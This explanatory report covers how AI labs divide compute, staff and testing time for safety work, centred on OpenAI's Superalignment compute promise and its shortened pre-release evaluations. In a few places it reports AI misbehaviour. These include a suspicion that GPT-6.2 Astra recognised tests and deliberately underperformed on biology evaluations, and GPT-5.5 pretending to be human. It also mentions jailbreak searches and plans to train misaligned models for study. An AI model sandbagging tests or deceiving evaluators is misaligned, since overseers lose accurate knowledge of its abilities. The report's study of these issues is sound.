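# Internal budgets, headcount and safety-team incentives inside AI labs

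## How an AI lab divides its chips, staff and time

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train their own large AI models. Most of their staff work on making the models more capable or turning them into products. A smaller number work on the risks. A safety team is a group whose main task is to reduce those risks. Some of its members research alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers and users intend. Others build safeguards (such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a nerve agent), watch for misuse, or protect the model's files from theft.

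An evaluation team has the narrower job of testing a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before the lab uses or sells it. The team might write a task such as breaking into a simulated company network, then run the model on it many times with the tools a real attacker would have. It might then compare the results with the lab's safety framework, the published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of risk.

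Both kinds of team need compute, people and time. Compute is the computing capacity used to train, test and run models, and labs measure it in chips, chip-hours or money. Safety researchers need a lot of it because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so they eventually have to experiment on models close to the size the lab sells. Time is the hardest of the three to buy, because evaluators can't finish their work until a nearly final model exists and must finish before its release. More chips let them run more tests at once, but someone still has to read the results, investigate the unusual ones, repair a safeguard and test again.

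Chips are scarce even at the richest companies. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at Nvidia, which makes the chips, were short of them. It also quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling the job of allocating them "pain and suffering". In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he told Kim that every team at OpenAI has people whose productivity depends directly on their compute, and that "the most intense internal conversations we have are about that allocation." A safety team therefore competes for chips with colleagues whose work serves paying customers.

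### Where safety sits in the accounts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the economics of AI, broke down Anthropic's 2025 spending and compared it with that of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. The percentages are shares of each company's total spending. Inference means running a finished model, here mostly for customers.

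| US$ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Inference compute | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), with all other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | counted under staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Epoch AI calls its estimates in the Anthropic column somewhat speculative. It worked from press reports of the company's projections in December 2025. A loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion implies total spending of $9.7 billion. The reports gave $4.1 billion for training models, and a gross margin of 40% implies that serving customers cost $2.7 billion. The 2,900 in the table is the remaining $2.9 billion, so it combines salaries with every other expense.

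Anthropic's own figures, released since, are higher than Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock listing, is dated October 26. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, drawing on that filing, put compute and infrastructure at $7.3 billion for 2025, against $6.8 billion in Epoch AI's two compute rows. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gave revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, which makes total operating costs about $12.65 billion. Part of the gap between this total and Epoch AI's may be accounting, since an operating loss includes depreciation and the projected loss that Epoch AI started from does not. Either way, compute takes more than half of the money, at 70% on Epoch AI's estimate and about 58% on the prospectus figures. Spending has also grown very fast. Epoch AI's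 *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

None of these breakdowns lists safety separately. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, lists three main costs: serving paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of the compute bill in the first half of 2026. Safety researchers' experiments presumably fall within that share, along with training the next model.

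Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of models it released. The other $4.5 billion covered experiments, basic research, generating artificial training data and other work. Outsiders can't tell whether safety work made up 1% of that $4.5 billion or 10%.

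I don't think secrecy is the whole explanation, or even that a safety line would settle much.

The boundary between safety work and product work is hard to draw because training a model to follow instructions counts as alignment and also makes a better product. A lab could double its reported safety spending by relabelling work it already does.

### The budget cycle

OpenAI's division of compute is the best documented, because Kahn (2024) spoke anonymously with half a dozen people familiar with one of its safety teams for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. Other labs may well divide their compute differently.

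Most large companies start their budget cycle with a plan for the year. At an AI lab, the number of chips to divide is largely fixed by then, because labs order chips long before they use them (Anthropic orders 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware). A lab that runs short can rent more at short notice, usually at a higher price.

OpenAI reassesses its compute budget every quarter, so a team can have fewer chips in the summer than it had in the spring without anyone breaking a rule. Between the quarterly meetings, researchers with a new project can ask for chip capacity beyond the budget, which OpenAI calls flex compute. Executives can refuse these requests, and Kahn's sources said they routinely refused those from the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems smarter than people.

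Leadership can also move resources at short notice without any team asking. When Google's Gemini model beat OpenAI's on benchmarks in late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "code red" and redirected resources to ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). This delayed an advertising service, so safety teams are not the only ones that can lose resources this way.

Labs allocate staff separately from chips, and there is less public information about how they do it. At a typical company, the annual plan sets a team's headcount, the number of posts it may fill. The manager then needs approval to open each post, finds a candidate, and waits for that person to start. Executives can freeze a post at any point before the offer goes out. Hiring and chip allocation can easily be mistimed, so that new researchers arrive in a quarter when the team has no chips for them, or chips arrive while half the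 posts are empty.

Announcements tend not to distinguish between allocating resources and releasing them. An allocation is the compute, posts or money that a plan or promise assigns to a team. Resources are released when the team can actually use them. If a team is allocated forty posts but has filled only twenty-five, it can't yet use the other fifteen. Similarly, a schedule may give evaluators four weeks to test a model, but if the engineers hand over a working model three weeks late and the launch date doesn't move, the evaluators have only one week.

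### What an unsteady budget does to a project

An unpredictable budget can hurt a team even when the average budget stays the same. The following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose a safety project needs compute for three consecutive quarters, and leadership grants each quarter's compute with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The project finishes only if it gets all three grants, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34.

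Two hypothetical teams each run one project after another for years, and every project needs three consecutive quarters of compute. The first team is guaranteed compute in seven quarters out of ten, scheduled so that no project has to stop halfway. It finishes a project every 4.3 quarters on average (3 ÷ 0.7). The second team also gets compute in seven quarters out of ten, but at random, and has to start its project again after every refusal. By the standard formula for the average wait for three successes in a row, it finishes a project every 6.4 quarters, so it completes about a third fewer projects with the same amount of compute.

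A sensible team would change what it attempts. Suppose it could also do small projects that take one quarter each. With guaranteed compute, the long project is better if it is worth more than three small ones. If grants are random and the team falls back on small projects after a refusal, the long project has to be worth about four and a half. The team would do a long project worth between three and four and a half small ones under a steady budget, but under random grants it never proposes that project, so the work is lost without anyone cancelling it.

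This result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that an interruption destroys the work already done. If the team can save its progress and resume later, a refusal only delays the project, and the team loses nothing on average from the random schedule. Some experiments can be resumed this way, but others can't, because by the time the chips come back the lab has moved to a new model or the researcher has left. The second assumption is that each grant is independent of the others. If grants come in long runs, so that a team with compute this quarter can be fairly sure of having it the next, the chance of finishing rises from 0.34 towards 0.7.

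Real cases rarely isolate the effect. One of Kahn's sources said a lack of compute held back the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish some research. That fits the illustration, but a budget that was simply too small would have had much the same result.

### What a lab rewards

A team's work depends on its budget, but also on pay and promotion, which affect what its members and the executives above them want to do. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, is the standard account of why such incentives are hard to design. It considers an employee with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure well and others hardly at all. In one of its examples, teachers who are paid by test scores may put less effort into encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

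A simplified version of their model shows how far the problem goes. An employee has one task that the employer measures perfectly and one that the employer can't measure. The employee puts some effort into the unmeasured task anyway, out of interest or pride. The employer offers a bonus for each unit of measured work. As the bonus rises, the employee does more of the measured work and, having only so much energy, less of the other. Call *d* the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. The best bonus per unit is then

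bonus = value of a unit of measured work − *d* × value of a unit of unmeasured work.

If measured and unmeasured work are each worth 1 to the employer and *d* is 0.8, the best bonus is 0.2, or a fifth of the measured work's value. If the unmeasured work is worth twice as much as the measured work, the formula gives a negative number, and the employer does better paying a flat salary. When the measurement is noisy, the best bonus shrinks towards zero, because a cautious employee dislikes pay that depends partly on luck.

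AI labs measure benchmark scores, launch dates and revenue. Much safety work is hard to measure because success means that something did not happen. An evaluator who searches for a dangerous ability for a month and finds nothing reports the same result as one who finds nothing after two days. A promotion committee looking for evidence will find more in the file of someone who shipped a product, and an annual bonus tied to launches also favors product work. This is an inference from the model, not a finding about how any particular lab pays its staff.

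An ordinary employee's daily work barely moves the value of the company, so shares probably have little effect on which tasks that person works on. They matter more for executives, who set budgets and release dates. Shares also give their holders a reason to fear a disaster, since it would hurt the company. That incentive is limited because the shares can't fall below zero, while the harm to everyone else could far exceed what the company is worth.

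As a remedy, Holmström and Milgrom suggested putting the measurable tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure ones in another. This is a decent argument for a separate safety team, whose members don't have to choose between working on a launch and running a test. But an executive still has to divide the chips every quarter between a team with a revenue figure and a team without one. A safety team that expects this comparison has another reason to choose projects that will show results in three months.

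The model may fit safety staff badly because many of them joined out of worry about the risks, and a bonus for other work will not easily draw them away; in the formula, their *d* is small. Careful work that the lab doesn't measure can also earn them respect from outside researchers. Neither motive helps much if the team doesn't get chips, and promotion still decides who runs the team. The model also assumes that the employer values the unmeasured work but struggles to reward it. If a lab's leaders put little value on safety work, a better bonus scheme will not change what they fund.

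## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to the Superalignment team

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a safety team called Superalignment and promised a fifth of its compute to the problem the team would work on. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of finding a way to control superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people, within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a cofounder, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Most of Leike's alignment team joined them, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

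OpenAI states the compute promise twice in the announcement. In the opening paragraph, it says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort." Further down, it says it is dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Much of the later confusion comes from the phrase "over the next four years," which adds a period but no schedule.

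In 2023, labs aligned their chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This only works if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a program too long and intricate for anyone to check, they may reward one that only looks right. OpenAI expected the method to fail on systems much smarter than the raters. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was on the Superalignment team, wrote in the *Superalignment* chapter of Situational Awareness that the team aimed to find a successor to this method that would still work where human supervision fails.

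OpenAI planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then to use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. To be able to trust such a system, the team had to learn how to train and check it. AI systems would help people judge the work of other AI systems, and researchers would study how a model trained on tasks people can supervise behaves on tasks they can't. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings. It would also train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods detected them.

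*OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a close reading of the announcement, called OpenAI's promise "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower" but doubted that the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier. Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount."

The announcement was also a job advertisement, inviting machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch fields. A fifth of OpenAI's computing power would have been a strong attraction for someone choosing between employers. OpenAI could therefore benefit from the promise immediately, though it would have to provide the computing power over four years of budget decisions.

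### What 20% could have meant

From the start, news outlets interpreted the promise in different ways. The South China Morning Post described it as 20% of the compute power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips OpenAI had yet to buy. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* reported it as 20% of "today's secured computing power", which is closer to OpenAI's wording.

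One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team could have been due 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

A made-up lab shows how much these differ. Suppose that when the lab makes the promise, it has secured enough compute to supply *C* chip-hours a year, and that its total compute doubles annually, from *C* in the first year to 2*C*, 4*C* and 8*C* in the next three. The percentages below are shares of the lab's total compute in each year.

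| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything, including later purchases | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3*C* |
| 0.2*C* every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.8*C* |
| 0.05*C* every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 0.2*C* |
| 0.01*C* for three years, then 0.17*C* | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% | 0.2*C* |

Under the most generous reading, the team would get fifteen times as much compute as under either of the two smallest. That reading also fits OpenAI's words worst, because "secured to date" seems to exclude later purchases. Under each of the two smallest readings, the team would get 1.3% of the compute the lab has over the four years.

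Most of the shrinkage comes from growth in the lab's total compute, since a promise fixed to today's compute becomes a smaller share of the total as the lab buys more chips. If this lab's compute quadrupled annually instead of doubling, a constant 0.2*C* would fall from 20% of the total in the first year to about 0.3% in the fourth.

"Secured" is also ambiguous, this time in the team's favour. A lab with 100,000 chips running and another 100,000 on order could say it has secured 200,000. A fifth of that is 40,000 chips, or 40% of those running on the day of the promise. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether it was counting chips on order.

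OpenAI did not promise all of the compute to the Superalignment team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, from developing new methods to "scaling them up to deployment." A product team that used a new alignment method on the next version of ChatGPT might then have counted some of its training compute toward the 20%. This would be a generous way of counting, but the announcement's wording allows it. Still, the opening paragraph mentions the team and the compute in the same sentence, so a new researcher reading it would reasonably have expected the team to get most of the compute.

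### What the team received

All of Kahn's sources said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. They said OpenAI made no separate allocation to honour the promise, and the team got its compute from the regular quarterly budget like everyone else.

The team's remaining option was to request flex compute. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team that its requests had been denied, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

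Superalignment kept asking for more compute than its budget provided, and OpenAI refused those requests. The team presumably had experiments waiting to run, which helps to answer a possible defence of OpenAI, that a new team can't use a fifth of a large lab's chips. A small allocation might have been all the team could handle in its first few months, while it hired people and wrote code. It was also small, with only about 25 people left when it closed.

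This inference is weaker than it looks, because Kahn doesn't report how large the requests were or how often executives refused other teams. Managers who expect a cut often ask for more than they need. If OpenAI was turning down most flex requests that winter, the refusals would show a company-wide shortage of chips rather than a particular reluctance to fund safety. Even then, the promise should have given Superalignment priority over most other teams.

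The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their vested shares, so readers can't tell how much of the budget each one saw. People who were unhappy with OpenAI may have been more willing to talk. But the sources agreed on the central claim, and Leike complained of a compute shortage under his own name.

### Before or after the board crisis

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever lost his board seat. Sutskever remained an employee until May 2024 but never came back to work. According to some press reports, he led the team remotely during those months, but Kahn's sources denied this.

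Five sources said the problems with compute got worse after this crisis, while another said the team had had them from the beginning. Leike's phrase, "over the past few months", fits the five sources' account, although he didn't say that the team had enough compute before then.

The two accounts may differ mostly in degree, though the likely cause is different in each. Saying that things got worse implies that there were already problems, and the sources who stressed the crisis also said the team had *never* come close to 20%, including in the four months before the crisis.

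If the shortage became serious only after November, the team's share had depended on Sutskever. The sources said he was the only member with enough influence inside OpenAI to argue successfully for compute. Leike still led the team, and OpenAI's public promise was unchanged, but neither was enough to get requests approved. A safety team that relies on one person's influence can lose its compute because of a dispute unrelated to its research.

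If the team was short of compute from the start, Sutskever's influence wasn't enough to secure it either, even though he was a cofounder, the chief scientist and a board member, and had just put his name to the promise. That would suggest that OpenAI never budgeted for the 20%, and that the team had to compete for chips each quarter like any other team. This seems the more worrying possibility, since few safety teams will ever have a more powerful advocate.

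The team's quarterly allocations from July 2023 onwards would do much to settle the matter, but Kahn's report doesn't include them.

### What the shortage did to the research

The team's best-known result came out in December 2023, a month after the crisis. The researchers used a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. They couldn't yet test how people would supervise a superintelligent system, so the weak model stood in for the people and the strong model for the system. If a strong model can learn the right behaviour from a weaker one that often makes mistakes, there is more hope that people can supervise a superintelligent system. Kahn describes the experiments as a success.

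In an example of such an experiment with invented numbers, a small model answers 60% of a set of test questions correctly, and a large model trained on the correct answers gets 90%. The researchers then train another copy of the large model on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones. If this copy only reproduces the small model's answers, it scores about 60%. If it scores 80%, it has closed two-thirds of the gap between 60% and 90%. Perhaps the large model had already learned a good deal about the subject, and the flawed answers were enough to show it which task to do.

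A result like this covers only part of the problem. The large model in the example has no tendency to deceive its teacher, but OpenAI's announcement was about systems that might go "rogue". The weak model may also make different mistakes than people would.

Experiments in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one need a lot of computing power. Six sizes of model make fifteen such pairs. Testing every pair on ten tasks takes 150 training runs, and comparing three training methods raises the number to 450. In a third of those runs, the student is the largest and most expensive model. A team short of compute would probably drop that model first, although researchers learn the most about future systems from it.

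Kahn doesn't name the ambitious ideas that the shortage reportedly held back. The July 2023 plan contains some plausible candidates, such as deliberately training misaligned models, which requires compute for models that will never be sold. The plan's most ambitious item was the automated alignment researcher. It isn't clear from Kahn's report whether the team proposed a specific version of any of these projects and had to give it up.

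Quarterly budgeting would also have slowed the team down. With flex compute, a researcher who had an idea two weeks after a quarterly meeting could start the experiment at once. Otherwise, the researcher would wait about eleven weeks for the next meeting, and another three months if the request was refused. Superalignment existed for a little over ten months, so the two waits together would have taken up more than half of that time.

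The larger plan might have failed even with more compute. OpenAI called the four-year goal "incredibly ambitious" and said success wasn't guaranteed. The team closed with more than three of those years left, and it had been without Sutskever since November. The evidence supports only the claim that the shortage slowed and narrowed the research.

### Leike's resignation and the end of the team

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as smart as any person, "that is both safe and beneficial." Leike, who left the same week, wrote in posts on May 17 that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point." He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman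 and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute," and that "it was getting harder and harder" to do the research. In the posts that the two Fortune articles quote, he didn't mention the 20% or say how much compute the team had received. The claim that OpenAI broke a specific promise came four days later, from the anonymous sources.

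OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Bloomberg reported that their work would become part of broader research efforts. Some of it may well have continued. But Superalignment had a leader who could ask for chips for this work, even if executives often refused. Researchers scattered among other teams would have to persuade managers with other priorities.

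Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike on X, writing that they were grateful for his work and that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model." They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing". In Kahn's summary, the company would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theories about how to make later ones safe. Kahn reports no figure for Superalignment's compute in the reply, and no denial that the team had been short of it.

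The shift toward testing current models is reasonable as research. Tests of a real model can show within weeks that a safeguard doesn't work, whereas a theory about superintelligence may turn out to be about the wrong kind of system. But the shift is a poor answer to the complaint about compute. In July 2023, OpenAI described Superalignment as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models, so more testing of those models would not fulfill the 20% promise.

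### The 1–2% figure

Two years later, daily.dev's short summary *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety* put the team's actual share of compute at 1–2%. It summarized a New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*.

The summary doesn't specify where the figure came from, or whether it is a share of OpenAI's compute in July 2023 or of the larger amount it had later. The figure is consistent with what Kahn's sources said, but that agreement would be weaker evidence if the New Yorker's reporters had spoken to some of the same people.

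Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. A fifth of that would be $1 billion, and 1–2% would be $50 million to $100 million. Divided among 25 people, the smaller share comes to between $2 million and $4 million each for a full year, which would be a large compute budget for many university researchers. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's promise was based on the compute it had secured by mid-2023, and the 1–2% may be a share of something broader than research compute.

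If Superalignment was to get most of the promised compute, Kahn's account rules out reading the promise as a fifth of all OpenAI's compute or as a constant 0.2*C* a year, since either would have given the team about 20% of OpenAI's compute in its first year.

A constant allocation of 0.05*C* is harder to exclude. A team receiving it could have told Kahn what his sources told him, because nobody would call 5% "close to 20%". The New Yorker figure does count against this reading, since 1–2% of the first year's compute in the illustration is 0.01*C* to 0.02*C*, less than half of the amount due. But this depends on how fast the lab's compute was growing, because 2% of the total would equal 0.05*C* once the total had reached 2.5*C*.

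The promise can still be read as back-loaded, with most of the computing power coming in later years. Kahn's source gave "1% or 2% for the first three years" as an example of what the promise might allow, and the New Yorker's figure is in the same range. Perhaps the source was thinking of what the team was getting at the time.

It seems unlikely that anyone at OpenAI was following a schedule that gave the team most of its compute later. The team was asking for compute that it didn't get, no one had told it that a larger share would come later, and OpenAI closed the team in the first year. There is a scientific case for such a schedule, because OpenAI's plan called for vast amounts of compute once an automated researcher existed and much less while people were still working out how to build one.

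Still, the wording protects OpenAI. OpenAI promised the compute to a problem that many teams might work on, so it could try to meet the promise by counting alignment work done anywhere in the company. The four years end in July 2027, and by then a fifth of its 2023 compute could be a very small part of what it has. Superalignment's leaders therefore had nothing they could enforce in the autumn of 2023. If OpenAI had published an amount for each quarter, they could have pointed to a shortfall within three months.

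### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

The team came up again in the spring of 2026, in sworn testimony. Elon Musk, another cofounder of OpenAI, had sued the company, Altman and Brockman. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) described the case as centred on OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a commercial venture, so the lawyers had little need to establish how many chips the team had received.

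Sutskever testified that Superalignment had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to a WIRED report in AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026). This view is to be expected from a former leader of the team, but his statement makes it harder to argue that executives withheld compute because he, as chief scientist, had lost interest in the project.

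Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on preparing for the risks of AGI, testified for Musk's side. She said OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products during her years there, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). When OpenAI's lawyers cross-examined her about compute, she agreed that commercial AI products needed a great deal of it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", meaning OpenAI's founding aim of benefiting humanity.

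Leike had said almost the opposite when he resigned, that a lack of compute was making his own research harder. The difference may come from their teams' work. Campbell's team worked on problems that can be studied with few chips, such as a few companies controlling most of the world's AI, while Superalignment had to train large models.

The Mendocino Voice's account of her testimony contains nothing about the 20% promise. According to the account, she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband Superalignment, more than six months after the date in the Fortune and WIRED reports. The May 2024 reports are more likely to be right about the date, since Kahn was writing within days of the event. Campbell was also describing the closure of her own team, and she or the reporter may have confused the two.

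The advisory jury sided with OpenAI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Her ruling concerned Musk's complaint about the change in OpenAI's corporate structure, and did not settle the dispute over Superalignment's compute that Kahn's sources described in 2024.

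## Time for safety testing before a release at OpenAI

When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, Altman and Brockman said the company would test each new model rigorously. The preparedness team does much of that work, checking models for abilities that could help cause a catastrophe, such as designing a biological weapon. How much the team can find out depends on how many days it gets with a nearly finished model.

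### What a round of tests requires

The model has to be close to final for safety testing because further training can change its behaviour. A team can practise on earlier versions and learn a lot from them, but it still has to check that the results hold for the version customers will get.

Evaluators then have to draw out what the model can do. When a model fails at a task, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have worded the request badly or given it the wrong tools. Finding out which takes several attempts by people who know the subject well. Because a success proves the ability but a failure doesn't rule it out, a model will tend to look safer when evaluators have less time. If they give up after spending three days trying to get it to carry out a cyberattack on a test network, it may still be able to do so.

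Rare behaviour takes many runs to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 100. A test of 100 runs has a 37% chance of missing the behaviour, and it takes about 300 runs to bring that down to 5%. Someone then has to check whether any odd results are real, which may mean changing the test and running it again.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before checking whether some results from one of its tests were false alarms. In that test, the model pretended to be human and gave overconfident answers more often than its predecessor. OpenAI suspected that some of these results were wrong and planned to investigate. The blogger thezvi argued in *GPT 5.5* that a lab without time to investigate a flawed test has to assume the worst until it does. The stakes were low in this case, but a test of whether a model helps with weapons can also produce an unclear result.

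### From GPT-4 to the models of spring 2025

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, according to a Financial Times report summarised in City AM's 2025 article *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that testers did the evaluations in a single week. Three people told the Post that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush so that OpenAI could meet its leaders' launch date, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

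A member of the preparedness team gave the Post a milder account, saying that a week had been enough to complete the tests, although the timing was "squeezed". The team had expected this and started rehearsing a few weeks earlier so that it could begin testing as soon as it had the model. It spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators standing by in several cities. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have limited time to analyse them.

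OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some of the model's multimedia features to continue its safety work. She also said OpenAI had committed to allocating more time in future. The Post's account doesn't include a number of days for this commitment, which makes it even harder to check than the promise of 20% of OpenAI's compute.

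Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that testing periods were still very short. Its eight sources said OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The tests had become less thorough, and OpenAI was spending less time and fewer resources on reducing risks. One tester told the paper, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

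Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) described the change as one from months to days, which probably overstates it. OpenAI tested GPT-4 before the Preparedness Framework existed, so the six months can't refer to the same set of tests as the week for GPT-4o. The six months may well also include time spent repairing the model between tests. But the sources in 2025 also said the tests had become less thorough, which a different way of counting probably wouldn't explain.

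When a reporter asked about the Financial Times story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which came out four days after the story. Under the framework, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because it applies only once testers have found the ability, and they are less likely to find it in three days than in three months.

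OpenAI also argued that automation makes testing faster, which is surely true to some extent. Suppose a round of tests takes ten days, four to run the tests and six for people to read the results and follow up on anything strange. If automation makes the runs four times as fast, the round still takes seven days. To get down to two or three, the lab has to automate the reading and follow-up too, and then it depends on an AI system to detect what a person would have noticed. That may be fine for a familiar test, but it is riskier when a new model misbehaves in a way nobody has seen before.

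Outside testers had similar complaints about time. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, wrote in April 2025 that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. By November 2026, some outsiders were getting much longer. Apollo Research, one of four groups that OpenAI chose as embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a lab), is sending six people for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But Apollo will spend that time studying how OpenAI trains and monitors its models, which doesn't guarantee anyone more time to test a particular model before its launch.

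### What system cards leave out

All of these testing periods come from anonymous sources or from the testers themselves. OpenAI's official account of its tests is the system card it publishes with a major model. A card covers which abilities OpenAI tested, how the model scored and which outside groups took part, but generally not when the testers got the model or how many people worked on the tests.

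OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarizes the safety work on GPT-6 Astra, describes a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks and says that the company's monitoring has a "significant compute cost". It does not give the number of days, staff or chips involved.

The card for GPT-5.6 gives a rare figure for the resources used in testing. OpenAI used over 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards on many kinds of request. The search would take about a month on 1,000 such chips and three days on 10,000, so its duration can't be worked out from the GPU hours alone. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, it would cost about $1 million. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, or about 5,000 times as much. The search was only one part of the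 testing, so this comparison is a poor guide to the total.

A card can still show that testing ended with an unclear result. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, found little progress on biological threats since GPT-6 Astra, but an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and did worse on purpose. OpenAI would need more experiments to confirm or rule this out. It deserves credit for publishing results that disagree with its own, but readers could judge the disagreement better if the card also gave the dates when each group received the model and had to report.

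### What a fixed launch date does

If a model reaches evaluators late and the launch date doesn't move, they have less time for safety testing, even if no one decided to cut it. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, said he had seen a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a product's shipping date.

A late finding is also harder to act on. By the last week before a launch, the lab has reserved chips to serve customers, briefed its business partners and perhaps booked a venue. Suppose a lab expects to lose $1 billion if it releases a model with a serious flaw, and evaluators think there is a 10% chance that they have found one. The expected loss from releasing the model is $100 million. If stopping would cost $20 million a month before the launch, the lab should stop. If stopping would cost $200 million on the last day, a lab that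 counts only its own losses would go ahead on the same evidence. In this example, evaluators would have to be at least 2% sure of the flaw to justify stopping a month before the launch and at least 20% sure on the last day, and they have had little time to become surer.

In April 2024, the preparedness team found a decent remedy for this. Its representative agreed a "fallback plan" with Mira Murati and other leaders, under which OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested if the tests of GPT-4o turned up anything alarming. In the example, a fallback that cuts the cost of stopping on the last day from $200 million to $50 million lowers the required confidence to 5%, so a 10% chance of a serious flaw is again enough to stop the launch. The plan made problems easier to report but didn't give the team more days for testing.

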